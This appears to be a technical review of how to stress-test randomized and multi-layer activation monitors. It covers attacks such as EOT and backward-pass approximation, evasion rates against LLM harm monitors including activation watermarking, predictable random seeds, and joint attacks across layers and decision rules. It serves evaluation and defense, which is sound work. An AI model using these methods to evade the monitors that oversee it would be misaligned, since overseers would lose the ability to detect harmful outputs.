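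In the same example, an attacker with a limit of 1.2 would evade the monitor every time if it always used the first probe, whereas choosing randomly between the two probes keeps the detection rate at 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a general condition for two classifiers. Randomizing beats using the better classifier alone only if the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change, exceeds the difference between their error rates under attack. They add that this share is hard to make large in practice, because a change that fools one classifier tends to fool the other.

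### Nine defenses from 2018

Testers learned much of this from defenses that failed. In their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with evidence of robustness against attackers with full access to the network. The study excluded two defenses with mathematical proofs of robustness and one said to be robust only against attackers without the weights.

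Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. Within the limits on attacks that each defense's developers had set, the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The attack on the seventh, which redraws each picture with an image generator, worked 45% of the time. The other two trained the classifier on attacked pictures, and the researchers could not lower the robustness that the developers had reported.

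The study sorts obfuscated gradients into three types by cause. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defense, so a gradient computed from a single draw is inaccurate. Vanishing or exploding gradients become extremely small or large, typically because the defense runs a network repeatedly, which makes the computation very deep.

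For the third type, the researchers made the attack search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the repeated computation leaves the resulting picture unchanged. The gradient then does not need to pass through the repetitions. For stochastic gradients they used EOT, and Eustratiadis and colleagues report that running EOT has since become a standard requirement for new randomized defenses. All nine defenses protected image classifiers, so the count of seven does not predict how many of today's activation monitors would fail. The causes apply more readily to monitors, since a monitor can also round its activations or draw its settings at random.

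### Steps without a useful gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced a new method for attacking defenses that shatter gradients, called backward pass differentiable approximation. Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes the output, and the backward pass finds how much each input number affects that output. The attack runs the forward pass exactly as the defense does, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a similar one that has a derivative.

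Suppose a monitor rounds an activation to the nearest whole number and multiplies it by 3. An activation of 2.4 gives a score of 6. Small changes to the activation either leave the score at 6 or make it jump, and the gradient at 2.4 is zero. Rounding leaves a number roughly unchanged, so the attacker ignores it on the backward pass and gets a gradient of 3. The attack then lowers the activation in steps of 0.2. The score stays at 6 for the first four steps, even though the approximate gradient has the correct sign throughout. On the fifth step the activation reaches 1.4, which rounds to 1, and the score drops to 3. Attacks of this kind often need more steps than usual, so a tester who stops early may wrongly conclude that rounding is an effective defense.

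Keeping the forward pass exact matters. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another, presumably because the attacker is then solving a slightly different problem.

One of the nine defenses turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. In its developers' own tests, a classifier with this encoding was about 50% accurate under an attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump from zero to one with a ramp on the backward pass, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0%. The developers had also combined the encoding with training on attacked pictures and claimed 80% accuracy, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than the same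 kind of training achieves without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attacks used in training, so the classifier never learned to withstand strong ones.

A step can both be random and lack a useful derivative. Another defense in the study dropped random pixels and filled the gaps with an optimization procedure, or rebuilt the image from patches of clean images. Its developers attributed its success partly to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged over draws, used an approximation on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

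### Stochastic activation pruning

Of the nine defenses, the one in Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, is the most similar to a randomized activation monitor because it randomizes the activations themselves. At each layer, it samples activations with probability proportional to their magnitude, sets those it never picks to zero, and scales up the rest to compensate.

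In most of their tests, Dhillon and colleagues averaged the gradient over 100 draws but took only one step. They also ran a short attack of several steps, with 10 draws per step. With pixel changes of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, this attack lowered the pruned network's accuracy from 83.3% to 76.7%. Pictures built against the ordinary, unpruned network lowered it to 50.8%. An attack that ignores the defense should not beat one that targets it, so this result is a typical sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the result to multi-step attacks on the pruned network being noisy and requiring a lot of computation.

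Athalye and colleagues also used 10 draws per step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% with a limit of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the earlier attack's 4 levels, and to 0% with a limit of 0.031. The two teams used different networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the number of draws clearly doesn't explain the difference in results. Athalye and colleagues had also fixed a numerical fault in the defense, which divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode. Throughout their study, they ran attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps, whereas the earlier attack had taken at most four steps at this limit.

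The probability of keeping an activation depends on its size, and therefore on the input image. A complete gradient would include a term for how that probability changes with the image. Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients of the randomized network without that term, and the attack still worked. An incomplete gradient can be enough to break a defense, but if the attack had failed, the missing term would have been one of the first things to check.

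### Random resizing and padding

The random resizing defense mentioned earlier shows a different mistake. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarged each picture from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 pixels. This allows 12,528 patterns. For their strongest test they chose 21 (five sizes, with the picture in the corners or the center) and built attacks to succeed on those. They then scored the attacked pictures under new random patterns. For one classifier the results were:

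| Attack | Accuracy on the 21 patterns | Accuracy on new random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One large step | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool, many steps | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, many steps | 0.6% | 62.9% |

Both multi-step attacks were almost perfect on the patterns used to build them and mostly failed on others. They overfit, like a probe that does well only on its training examples. An attack that takes many steps against the same 21 patterns can exploit details peculiar to them. DeepFool also looks for the smallest change that flips the label, which probably made it even less effective on new patterns, since a picture that barely crosses the boundary under one pattern can easily fall back under a slightly different one. The single-step attack was too crude to overfit. It was the weakest on the 21 patterns but the strongest on new ones, where it produced the defense's headline figure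 of 32.8%.

Xie and colleagues also ran a test with only four patterns that differed by a one-pixel shift, building attacks on three and testing them on the fourth. The classifier was still 97.2% accurate against DeepFool, which they took as evidence that padding protects it. But the result also shows that the attack was narrowly fitted to the other three patterns.

Athalye and colleagues sampled new patterns at every step. Any one pattern may never recur, so only changes that work across patterns generally keep helping the attack. This brought the 32.8% down to zero, with no pixel changing by more than 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. A picture that fooled the classifier on 90% of draws would meet that standard only 35% of the time, and one that fooled it on 99% would meet it 90% of the time, so the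 attacked pictures must have worked on nearly every pattern. Against stochastic activation pruning, the same standard left accuracy just under 10% at the larger limit, compared with 0% without the ten-out-of-ten requirement.

### Scoring on held-out draws

Xie and colleagues made their error in building the attack, but they scored it on fresh draws, so the overfitting is visible in their results. A tester who scores an attack on the same draws used to build it makes the opposite mistake and underestimates the monitor. DeepFool's 0.6% would have suggested that the defense had almost completely failed, when that attack had barely damaged it.

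A held-out draw is one that the tester uses only to score an attack, never to build it. If the monitor has few enough draws to list, as with the 120 sets of probes, the tester can calculate the exact probability of an alarm. Otherwise, the tester estimates it by sampling held-out draws. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues scored each of their 1,000 attacked images on 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the attacks produced the intended wrong label on 96.4% of an image's transformations.

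A tester who chooses between attacks also needs separate draws to score the winner. Suppose a tester runs 20 versions of an attack, each of which truly evades the monitor on half of all draws, and tries each version on 10 draws. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one version will evade on 8 or more. If the tester reports that version's result, the reported evasion rate will be at least 80%, when the true rate is 50%. Scoring the chosen version on a new set of draws avoids this error. For their 3D objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used 100 held-out transformations to set the attack's strength and sampled 100 at evaluation time to score it. Testers should likewise score an attack built on several secret keys using keys that the attack has never used.

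With more held-out draws, the tester can estimate the chance of an alarm for one picture more precisely. If the true chance is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 draws, 5 with 100, and 1.6 with 1,000. Ten draws are too few to distinguish a monitor that catches the picture half the time from one that catches it two-thirds of the time.

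## What randomness still protects

Averaging over draws weakens a randomized monitor but does not necessarily defeat it. In the invented test of the ten-probe monitor, knowing the draw in advance raised the attacker's success rate from 45% to 81%. How much of that difference remains in practice depends on when the monitor draws. If it draws again for every request, the attacker can resend a blocked picture and hope for a more favorable draw. Resending doesn't help if the monitor keeps one secret draw for the whole deployment, but the attacker can then reuse any picture that gets through until the operator changes the secret.

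### Ten attempts

Suppose a monitor with fresh draws catches a certain picture 90% of the time, and the attacker sends it ten times. The draws are independent, so the chances multiply:

chance that the monitor catches all ten = 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.35 = 0.65

This assumes that the attacker needs only one success and that alarms have no consequences. On average, the attacker sets off nine alarms before the first success, so an operator who reads them has plenty of warning.

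If the first alarm ends the attacker's access, repetition helps the operator. The attacker succeeds at all only if the first attempt gets through, which has a probability of 0.1. The probability of ten successes in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. This assumes that the operator acts before the next request arrives and that the attacker can't return. An attacker with ten accounts can make one attempt from each, which brings the probability of at least one success back to 0.65. If the operator waits for the third alarm to spare honest users, that probability is 0.27 (1 − 0.9³) even with a single account.

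Both calculations treat 0.9 as the detection rate for a single picture, but test results usually give an average over many pictures. If the monitor always catches nine pictures in ten and always misses the tenth, the attacker's chance stays at 0.10 however often they resend a picture. If it always catches half of the pictures and catches the other half 80% of the time, the average is again 0.9, but the attacker has a 0.45 chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. With an average of 0.9, that chance can be at most 0.65. Testers therefore need the alarm rate for each picture to predict the effect of repetition.

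### Removing the randomness

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) turns this arithmetic into a general argument against randomized classifiers. Suppose a randomized classifier has probability p of labeling an attacked picture correctly. Its deterministic version makes one random draw in advance and always uses it, so before that draw, its chance of being right is also p. If the attacker submits the picture N times, the randomized classifier is right every time with probability pᴺ. The deterministic version gives the same answer each time, so its chance of being right every time is still p. If p is between 0 and 1 and the attacker submits the picture more than once, pᴺ is smaller than p, so the randomized classifier is always less likely to be right every time.

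The proof covers only an attacker who resends the same input. An attacker could also send ten different pictures to the deterministic version. If each has an independent 10% chance of fooling it, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 0.65. Removing the randomness therefore stops only the easiest kind of retry, which is resending the same picture.

The researchers measured how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing, a defense that adds noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, as in the original defense, repeated attempts made the randomized version less robust than the fixed one.

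They also tested whether randomness helps against a single gradient attack by comparing three defenses with deterministic versions that reuse the same noise. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more noisy copies, which suggests the protection came from the voting. The results were also almost identical for the two versions of a second defense, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with the classifier's own model of typical pictures.

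The third, DiffPure, cleans the picture with a separate image generator. Under attack, it kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns and 67% with a single pattern. Three patterns were enough to match fresh noise. Most of the robustness therefore didn't need unpredictable draws, though the loss of 21 percentage points with one pattern is substantial. Changing the noise between steps also makes an attack's gradients less consistent, so some of those 21 points may reflect a weaker attack rather than real protection, and the comparison can't separate the two. The figures date from 2023 and cover one attack, so they are not a current estimate of DiffPure's strength.

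*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026), a more recent image defense, gave a similar result. It distorts the scores a classifier returns to confuse attackers who search by trial and error. On one network, accuracy under the most damaging attack tested was 61.3% for the randomized version and 60.9% for the deterministic one. Fu, Guo and Luo consider the randomized version easier to bypass and use it only for their proofs.

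A monitor can also keep some randomness while using the same draw each time a picture is sent. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defense against copying a classifier through its public interface, picks some of its random settings for each input from a fixed seed, so repeated queries return the same answer and reveal nothing new. A monitor could similarly compute its draw from the picture and a secret key. But an honest user whose picture raises a false alarm would then get that alarm every time. Attackers could also easily respond by changing one pixel very slightly, which produces a new input and probably a new draw. The key must stay secret because a draw computed from the input appears independent of it only to people without the key. Dbouk and Shanbhag assume this independence in their analysis, so that an attacker can't influence the draw.

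### When a mixture beats its members

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that randomizing never improves on the best possible error rate when there is no attacker. Theoretical results for the case with an attacker appear to conflict, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do.

The case for randomness comes from game theory. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one with a better worst-case guarantee. Their proof assumes two labels and an attacker who is penalized slightly for changing inputs, based on either the number changed or the distance moved. Such an attacker doesn't change an input if no permitted change would flip the classifier's decision. The defender can exploit this by adjusting the classifier, and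 the attacker can then adjust too, so no fixed pair of strategies is stable. In their experiments on small photographs, a randomized mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked photographs. Dbouk and Shanbhag later wrote that existing methods for building such mixtures had turned out more vulnerable than first claimed.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, found exactly when a mixture beats its members. This extends the condition for two classifiers given earlier to any number. For each picture, they compare the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool separately with the largest share that a single change can fool together. The difference is the gap:

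error of the mixture = average error of its members − average gap

Suppose a monitor picks one of ten probes at random, and an attacker can evade any of them but no more than six with the same change. The best attack then evades the monitor 60% of the time instead of every time, a gap of 0.4. Picking at random beats always using the best probe only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the average probe's error under attack and the best probe's. Adding a very weak probe for variety can therefore make the monitor worse.

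Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if ten classifiers each fail on 60% of attacked pictures, choosing among them at random cannot bring the failure rate below 6%. They also showed that a randomized ensemble is never worse than its worst member. This is not guaranteed when the classifiers' scores are averaged into one deterministic decision, even if every classifier is robust on its own.

### When a fixed rule does as well

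Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also proved the main result against randomness, which is that for any randomized classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. A monitor's decision has two labels, alarm and no alarm, so the result applies to monitors.

Let m be the lowest alarm probability that the attacker can reach with a permitted change. The randomized monitor catches this attack with probability m. A deterministic monitor can instead compute the alarm probability and raise an alarm whenever it exceeds a fixed cutoff. This monitor catches every permitted attack if the cutoff is below m. If cutoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a share m of them lie below m, so the deterministic monitors catch as many attacks on average as the randomized one. They also raise as many false alarms on average. At least one cutoff must therefore have a total error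 no higher than the randomized monitor's.

In the two-probe example from the previous section, with a distance limit of 1.2, picking a probe at random caught the best attack half the time. A fixed rule that raises an alarm when either probe does would catch it every time, because the attacker can't evade both probes within that limit.

That rule may also raise more false alarms. If each probe flags a different 1% of harmless inputs, picking one at random gives a false-positive rate of 1%, while the fixed rule gives 2%. The theorem guarantees a lower total error, but not a higher detection rate at the same false-positive rate, which is the comparison that matters for monitors. To make that comparison, a developer still has to set both versions to the same false-positive rate and attack each one.

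The deterministic version also has to compute the alarm probability. This takes little compute for the ten-probe monitor, because ten scores determine the result for all 120 draws. Random noise has infinitely many possible draws, but *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over a fixed sample of them can stay close to the original classifier's performance. The sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can make. If each of 3,072 pixel values can go up, go down or stay the same, that logarithm is about 3,400.

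Randomness may be more valuable when there are more than two labels. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) studied this case for discrete data in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* and concluded that randomness can play a crucial role.

### A guarantee from noise

Fresh noise can provide something that few defenses offer, a proof that holds against every attack. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) analyzes classifiers that add normally distributed noise to the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance d, the probability of any output can change by at most:

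2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.25, the limit is about 0.20, so an alarm probability of 0.90 can't fall below 0.70, however much computing power the attacker has.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the change grows. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 0.03 gives a distance of 1.66. The limit is then 0.90, so the proof doesn't rule out the alarm probability falling to zero. The guarantee also covers only one attempt, with noise that the attacker can't predict. If the alarm probability falls to 0.70, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Lucas and colleagues point out that a related guarantee, for randomized smoothing, no longer holds once the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. In their experiments, attackers who knew the noise did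 no better than those who didn't, but a developer who fixes the noise can no longer cite the proof.

### A secret direction in the activations

A secret that stays fixed for a whole deployment helps only if detectors built with different secrets behave differently. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that retraining a file classifier from a new random start gave only limited protection, while scrambling its input with a secret key worked much better. Ordinary probes have the same weakness as the retrained classifier, because probes trained from different random starts tend to find the same pattern in the activations.

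Activation watermarking, the method of Aremu and colleagues, trains the language model to produce a random pattern for the monitor to detect, whereas an ordinary probe looks for a pattern already in the network. The provider uses a secret key to generate a random direction, which has one number for each activation in a layer. It then fine-tunes the model so that activations point along this direction during harmful answers and the opposite way during harmless ones. A second term in the training loss penalizes changes to the model's outputs.

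The monitor uses cosine similarity to measure how closely activations match the direction. It multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite ways. For example, activations of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0) have a similarity of 3/5, or 0.6. The monitor averages the similarity over the answer, giving later tokens more weight, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. In a layer with 4,000 activations, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so someone who knows one key learns almost nothing about another.

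The method can use a separate direction at each of several layers and add up the similarities. But the implementation notes describe choosing a single layer, and the comparison of settings covers an early, a middle and a late layer, with the late one working best. The results are therefore evidence about the secret key, but they provide little evidence about whether using several layers adds protection.

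The attacker in the threat model knows everything except the key and never sees an alarm. The attacker wins only if the first harmful answer raises no alarm. Repetition favors the operator under this rule, which assumes that someone acts on the alarm. If the operator ignored its logs, an attacker with a 37% chance of success per attempt would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts.

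To test the method, the researchers ran an automated search for prompts that draw harmful answers from the model. In one version the search ignored the monitor. In the other it also tried to evade a substitute detector, which for activation watermarking was one with a different key. The evasion rates at a 1% false-positive rate were:

| Monitor | Search ignores the monitor | Search uses a substitute detector |
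|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a text classifier | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3Guard, a text classifier | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Activation watermarking | 0.68 | 0.37 |

For activation watermarking, 0.37 is the average across pairs of different keys, and individual pairs ranged from 0.24 to 0.59. The researchers tested each key on 200 harmless prompts. A 1% false alarm rate is two prompts in a sample that size, so the actual rates could differ noticeably from 1%.

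In the table, the search that didn't account for the monitor evaded activation watermarking at a rate of 0.68, compared with 0.37 for the search designed to evade it. Aremu and colleagues say that evading one random key doesn't carry over to another, but that would explain a lack of improvement, not a drop. The two rates come from different sets of harmful answers, so they aren't strictly comparable, but an attacker can use whichever search works better. The higher of the two rates is 0.68 for activation watermarking and 0.88 to 0.93 for the other monitors. Activation watermarking is still the best of the four, but by much less than the comparison of 0.37 with 0.79 suggests.

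The fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on seven standard benchmarks by up to 2.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in programming. Changing the key, which would be necessary after every leak, means repeating the fine-tuning. This took about four hours on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion weights and would take longer for larger models.

### The four-key test

If evading one wrong key isn't enough, an attacker might look for prompts that evade several keys at once. Aremu and colleagues tested this with four keys and kept a fifth for scoring. Of 1,000 candidate prompts, 16 drew harmful answers without an alarm under all four keys, and 6 of those 16 also evaded the fifth. That rate of 37.5% (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%) is close to the 37% rate for a single wrong key. They found no evidence that using several keys improves the attack.

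If prompts that passed four keys evaded a new key 80% or 90% of the time, six successes out of 16 would be very unlikely. But the sample is too small to exclude a moderate improvement. If the true rate were 50%, six or fewer successes would still occur 23% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 50% from 37% would require about 110 prompts that passed all four keys, or about 7,000 starting candidates at the same yield. It would also require several held-out keys, because the interval reflects the small number of prompts but not the differences between keys, which were large in the single-key test.

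If evading each key were an independent event with a chance of 0.37, about 19 in 1,000 prompts would pass all four keys, close to the observed 16. If instead 40% of the prompts evaded nearly every key and the rest almost none, the rate for a single key would be about the same, but roughly 400 in 1,000 would pass all four. The observed count is therefore evidence against a large pool of prompts that evade any key. The match between 16 and 19 means less than it seems to, because the 0.37 counts only harmful answers, and some of the 1,000 candidates may have drawn harmless ones. The researchers also note that evading different keys need not be independent.

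They also report that only 6 of the 1,000 candidates (0.6%) succeeded overall. This understates the threat, because their attacker has unlimited computing power and can discard 984 of the candidates before sending anything to the provider. The relevant success rate is 37.5%, or 6 of the remaining 16 prompts.

The paper doesn't make clear how strongly the search optimized for evading all four keys. According to a table caption, the attack optimizes against the four detectors jointly, but the main text describes a filter that keeps a candidate only if it evades all four. A filter can only select from what the search produces, whereas optimizing the average over keys, as in EOT, would guide the search towards prompts that work under all of them. Even if the search did use the four detectors, the paper's stated reward is all or nothing, so a candidate that evaded three keys would have scored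 no better than one that evaded none. The test therefore shows that filtering didn't help much, but it doesn't show what a proper attack on the average would achieve.

Such an attack may make some progress because detection depends on more than the key keeping the direction secret. The model must also have learned to treat the answer as harmful. If the fine-tuning missed some kind of harmful answer, the activations for it will match the secret direction poorly whatever the key is. Aremu and colleagues believe this explains why some evasion still carries over from one key to another. They also concede that stronger attacks than theirs may exist and that their results don't cover attackers with full access to the detector.

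### Predictable draws

This protection works only if the attacker can't predict the secret or the draw. Computers usually produce random numbers with an algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence. Anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can compute the whole sequence. If an attacker has the seed of a monitor that uses fresh draws, they can predict its next draw, and the randomness no longer protects it.

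*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines how popular machine-learning software chooses its seeds. Keras, a widely used library, uses the fixed text "global_seed" by default. TensorFlow Privacy, which adds noise to protect personal data, takes the seed for some of that noise from the computer's clock. If the clock counts microseconds, an attacker who knows when the program started to within ten seconds has only about ten million possible seeds to try (about 23 bits of secrecy), which an ordinary computer can do quickly. JAX, another common framework, requires developers to supply their own seed, which makes experiments easy to repeat but is dangerous if the seed used for testing stays in the deployed product.

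An unpredictable seed isn't enough either, because most random number generators used in machine learning are built for speed, and someone who sees enough of their output may be able to work out the rest. Cryptographic generators are designed to prevent this by making their output indistinguishable from true randomness to any practical algorithm. Prabhu and colleagues say that security-sensitive applications need a secret seed that is drawn from a large range and replaced often. Cryptographic generators are slower, which matters for a defense that adds noise to thousands of activations. But a monitor that only picks three probes out of ten needs about seven random bits per request, which the operating system can supply with almost no delay.

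The same rule applies to fixed keys. In one experiment, Aremu and colleagues gave each of 20 fictional people a separate direction so that the monitor could tell whose private details an answer had revealed. It identified the right person 80% of the time. They generated the directions from the seeds 0 to 19. This is harmless in an experiment, but a provider that did the same in deployment would have no secret.

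Attacking the monitor under held-out draws won't reveal this problem, because predictable draws can look random in a test. Testers have to read the code the operator runs and find out where the seed comes from, who can see it and when it changes.

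## Attacking all layers and the decision rule together

To evade a monitor that reads many layers, a single input has to look harmless at enough of them that the decision rule doesn't flag it. A test must therefore search for one such input. Finding a different input for each layer is much easier and is weak evidence that the whole monitor can be evaded.

### One input for every layer

Take the two probes from the example on averaging over draws, and suppose that they now read two layers of the same classifier:

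score A = 3 × first + second

score B = −3 × first + second

The monitor uses both probes on every picture and raises an alarm if either score is above its threshold. Both scores start 0.08 above their thresholds, and no pixel may change by more than 0.03. Lowering both pixels by 0.03 reduces A by 0.12, which takes it below its threshold, but raises B by 0.06. Raising the first pixel and lowering the second takes B below its threshold but raises A by 0.06. No permitted picture gets past the monitor, because a change to the first pixel raises one score as much as it lowers the other, and changing the second pixel can lower each score by only 0.03. A tester who attacked the probes one at a time would still report that both had failed.

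Testing layers separately can also make a monitor look stronger than it is. If the monitor averages scores from five layers and the tester can't lower the score at one of them, low scores at the other four may still keep the average below the threshold.

Real detectors show the same gap. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three detectors of altered pictures. One examined the picture itself, one read activations from the network's inner layers, and one read the final hidden layer. Each detector missed every picture built against it. But pictures built against the final-layer detector got past the detector that examined the picture itself only 21% of the time, and past the inner-layer detector 18% of the time. Attacking each detector separately, even with 100% success, therefore doesn't measure how often one picture can fool all three.

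### The joint objective

A joint attack puts every layer into one loss. For each layer, the tester can define an excess, which is positive when that layer would raise an alarm:

excess = (score − threshold) / typical spread of the layer's scores

The attack then lowers:

joint loss = goal loss + c × combination of all the excesses

The goal loss is low when the classifier outputs a wrong label, and the constant c balances the two aims. Every term depends on the same pixels, so each step accounts for all the layers.

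Dividing by the spread keeps one layer from dominating just because its scores are large. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) describes this problem in attacks on groups of object detectors, whose losses can differ widely. Models with large losses dominated the search, and the attack succeeded less often against the others. The six-layer monitor in *Telling FIBS* already does something similar by dividing each layer's activations by their typical size before scoring them.

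The simplest combination is the sum of the excesses. However, an attack can also lower this sum by pushing down a layer that is already silent. Reducing one layer's excess from −1 to −5 lowers the sum by 4, even if another layer stays at 2 and keeps raising the alarm. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) raises this objection to attacks on an averaged model, where a classifier that is already fooled still contributes to the gradient and can steer the search away from better changes. Counting negative excesses as zero stops silent layers from contributing to the gradient.

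Another option is to lower only the largest excess, which is zero or below exactly when no layer flags the input. But its gradient comes from one layer at a time, and a step that lowers that layer's excess may raise another's, so the attack can end up switching back and forth between layers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, found a workable compromise between attacking the average and the worst case of several image classifiers. Their attack lowers a weighted sum of the classifiers' losses. After each change to the image, it increases the weights of the classifiers that are currently hardest to fool, while a second term pulls the weights back towards equality. An extremely strong pull gives the plain average, and no pull gives the worst case.

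They compared this reweighting with the plain average on four classifiers of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.2. The average attack fooled all four classifiers at once on 48% of pictures, and the reweighted attack did so on 90%. Under the average attack, two classifiers were almost completely defeated, while the other two were still 41% and 35% accurate. Reweighting reduced those two to 7% and 6%, while accuracy on the easy pair rose by about one percentage point. When the limit was on the number of changed pixels, the reweighted attack's advantage was smaller, at 92% against 84%. A tester who used only the average attack in the first comparison would have greatly overestimated the ensemble's robustness.

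The monitor's actual decision rule can be a poor objective for an attack. If the rule counts alarms, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and even a smooth rule can guide the attack poorly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that, against classifiers whose probabilities are averaged into one output, optimizing the sum of the classifiers' separate losses worked better than optimizing the loss of the averaged output for the same number of steps.

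The search can therefore use a different objective from the rule used to score the result. Testers should try several objectives, run the monitor's exact rule on each finished picture, and count a picture as a success if any objective succeeded on it. Athalye and colleagues likewise recommend keeping the best attack for each picture instead of reporting the one with the best average.

### How the decision rule changes the target

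Suppose an attacker has found four altered pictures, all with the wrong label, and a monitor scores each at five layers. Every layer's threshold is 1.

| Scores at the five layers | Any layer above 1 | Average above 1 | Majority above 1 | Second-highest above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 3.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
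| 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, −1.0, −1.0 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| 3.0, 3.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

An attack that minimizes the sum of scores would select the third picture, which gets past only the averaging monitor. An attack that minimizes the highest score would select the first, which gets past all four monitors. The second attack isn't always better, though, because keeping every layer from flagging the picture can take a larger change than the attacker is allowed. Both attacks would discard the fourth picture, which has the highest sum and ties for the highest single score, even though it evades a majority vote.

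Under an any-alarm rule, the attacker must lower the highest score. Under an averaging rule, one very low score can offset a high one, so the attacker can concentrate on the layers whose scores are easiest to lower. A ranked-score rule raises an alarm when, for example, the second-highest score passes the threshold, so the attacker can leave one layer's score above it. (CrossMax, a rule for image classifiers examined in a later section, also uses ranked scores.) A majority vote among five layers lets the attacker leave two above the threshold.

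The attacker must then decide which layers to give up on. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) solves this for three classifiers by attacking each of the three possible pairs. With 25 layers, the attacker needs to stop any 13 from flagging the input, and there are about 5.2 million ways to choose those 13. A practical attack could concentrate at each step on the 13 layers with the lowest scores. It may settle on a bad set early, so the tester should restart it from different sets before concluding that the monitor is strong.

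The table uses the same layer thresholds for every decision rule, but a fair comparison requires the rules to have the same false-positive rate. Suppose each of seven layers flags 10% of harmless inputs. If their mistakes are independent, an any-alarm rule flags 52% of harmless inputs and a majority vote flags 0.3%. If all the layers make the same mistakes, both rules flag 10%. Real layers will share some of their mistakes, so the developer has to calibrate the complete rule on harmless data instead of calculating its false-positive rate from those of the separate layers.

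### How much protection extra layers add

A simple case shows how much the layers' similarity matters. Suppose a monitor has k linear probes and raises an alarm if any probe's score exceeds its threshold. Each probe's gradient with respect to the input has length 1, each score is 1 above its threshold, and every pair of gradients has cosine similarity r. The attacker wants the shortest change to the input, in Euclidean distance, that brings every score down to its threshold.

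A change d lowers a probe's score by the dot product of −d and that probe's gradient, so each of these products must be at least 1. Adding up all k conditions gives:

−d · G ≥ k

Here G is the sum of the gradients. Its squared length is k, from each gradient multiplied by itself, plus k(k − 1)r, from all the pairs. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so:

length of d ≥ k / √(k + k(k − 1)r) = √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

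The attacker can reach this minimum by moving directly against G. Every gradient has the same dot product with G, namely 1 + (k − 1)r, so all the scores fall at the same rate and reach their thresholds together. The results for several values are:

| Number of probes | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.08 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
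| 100 | 10 | 2.19 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

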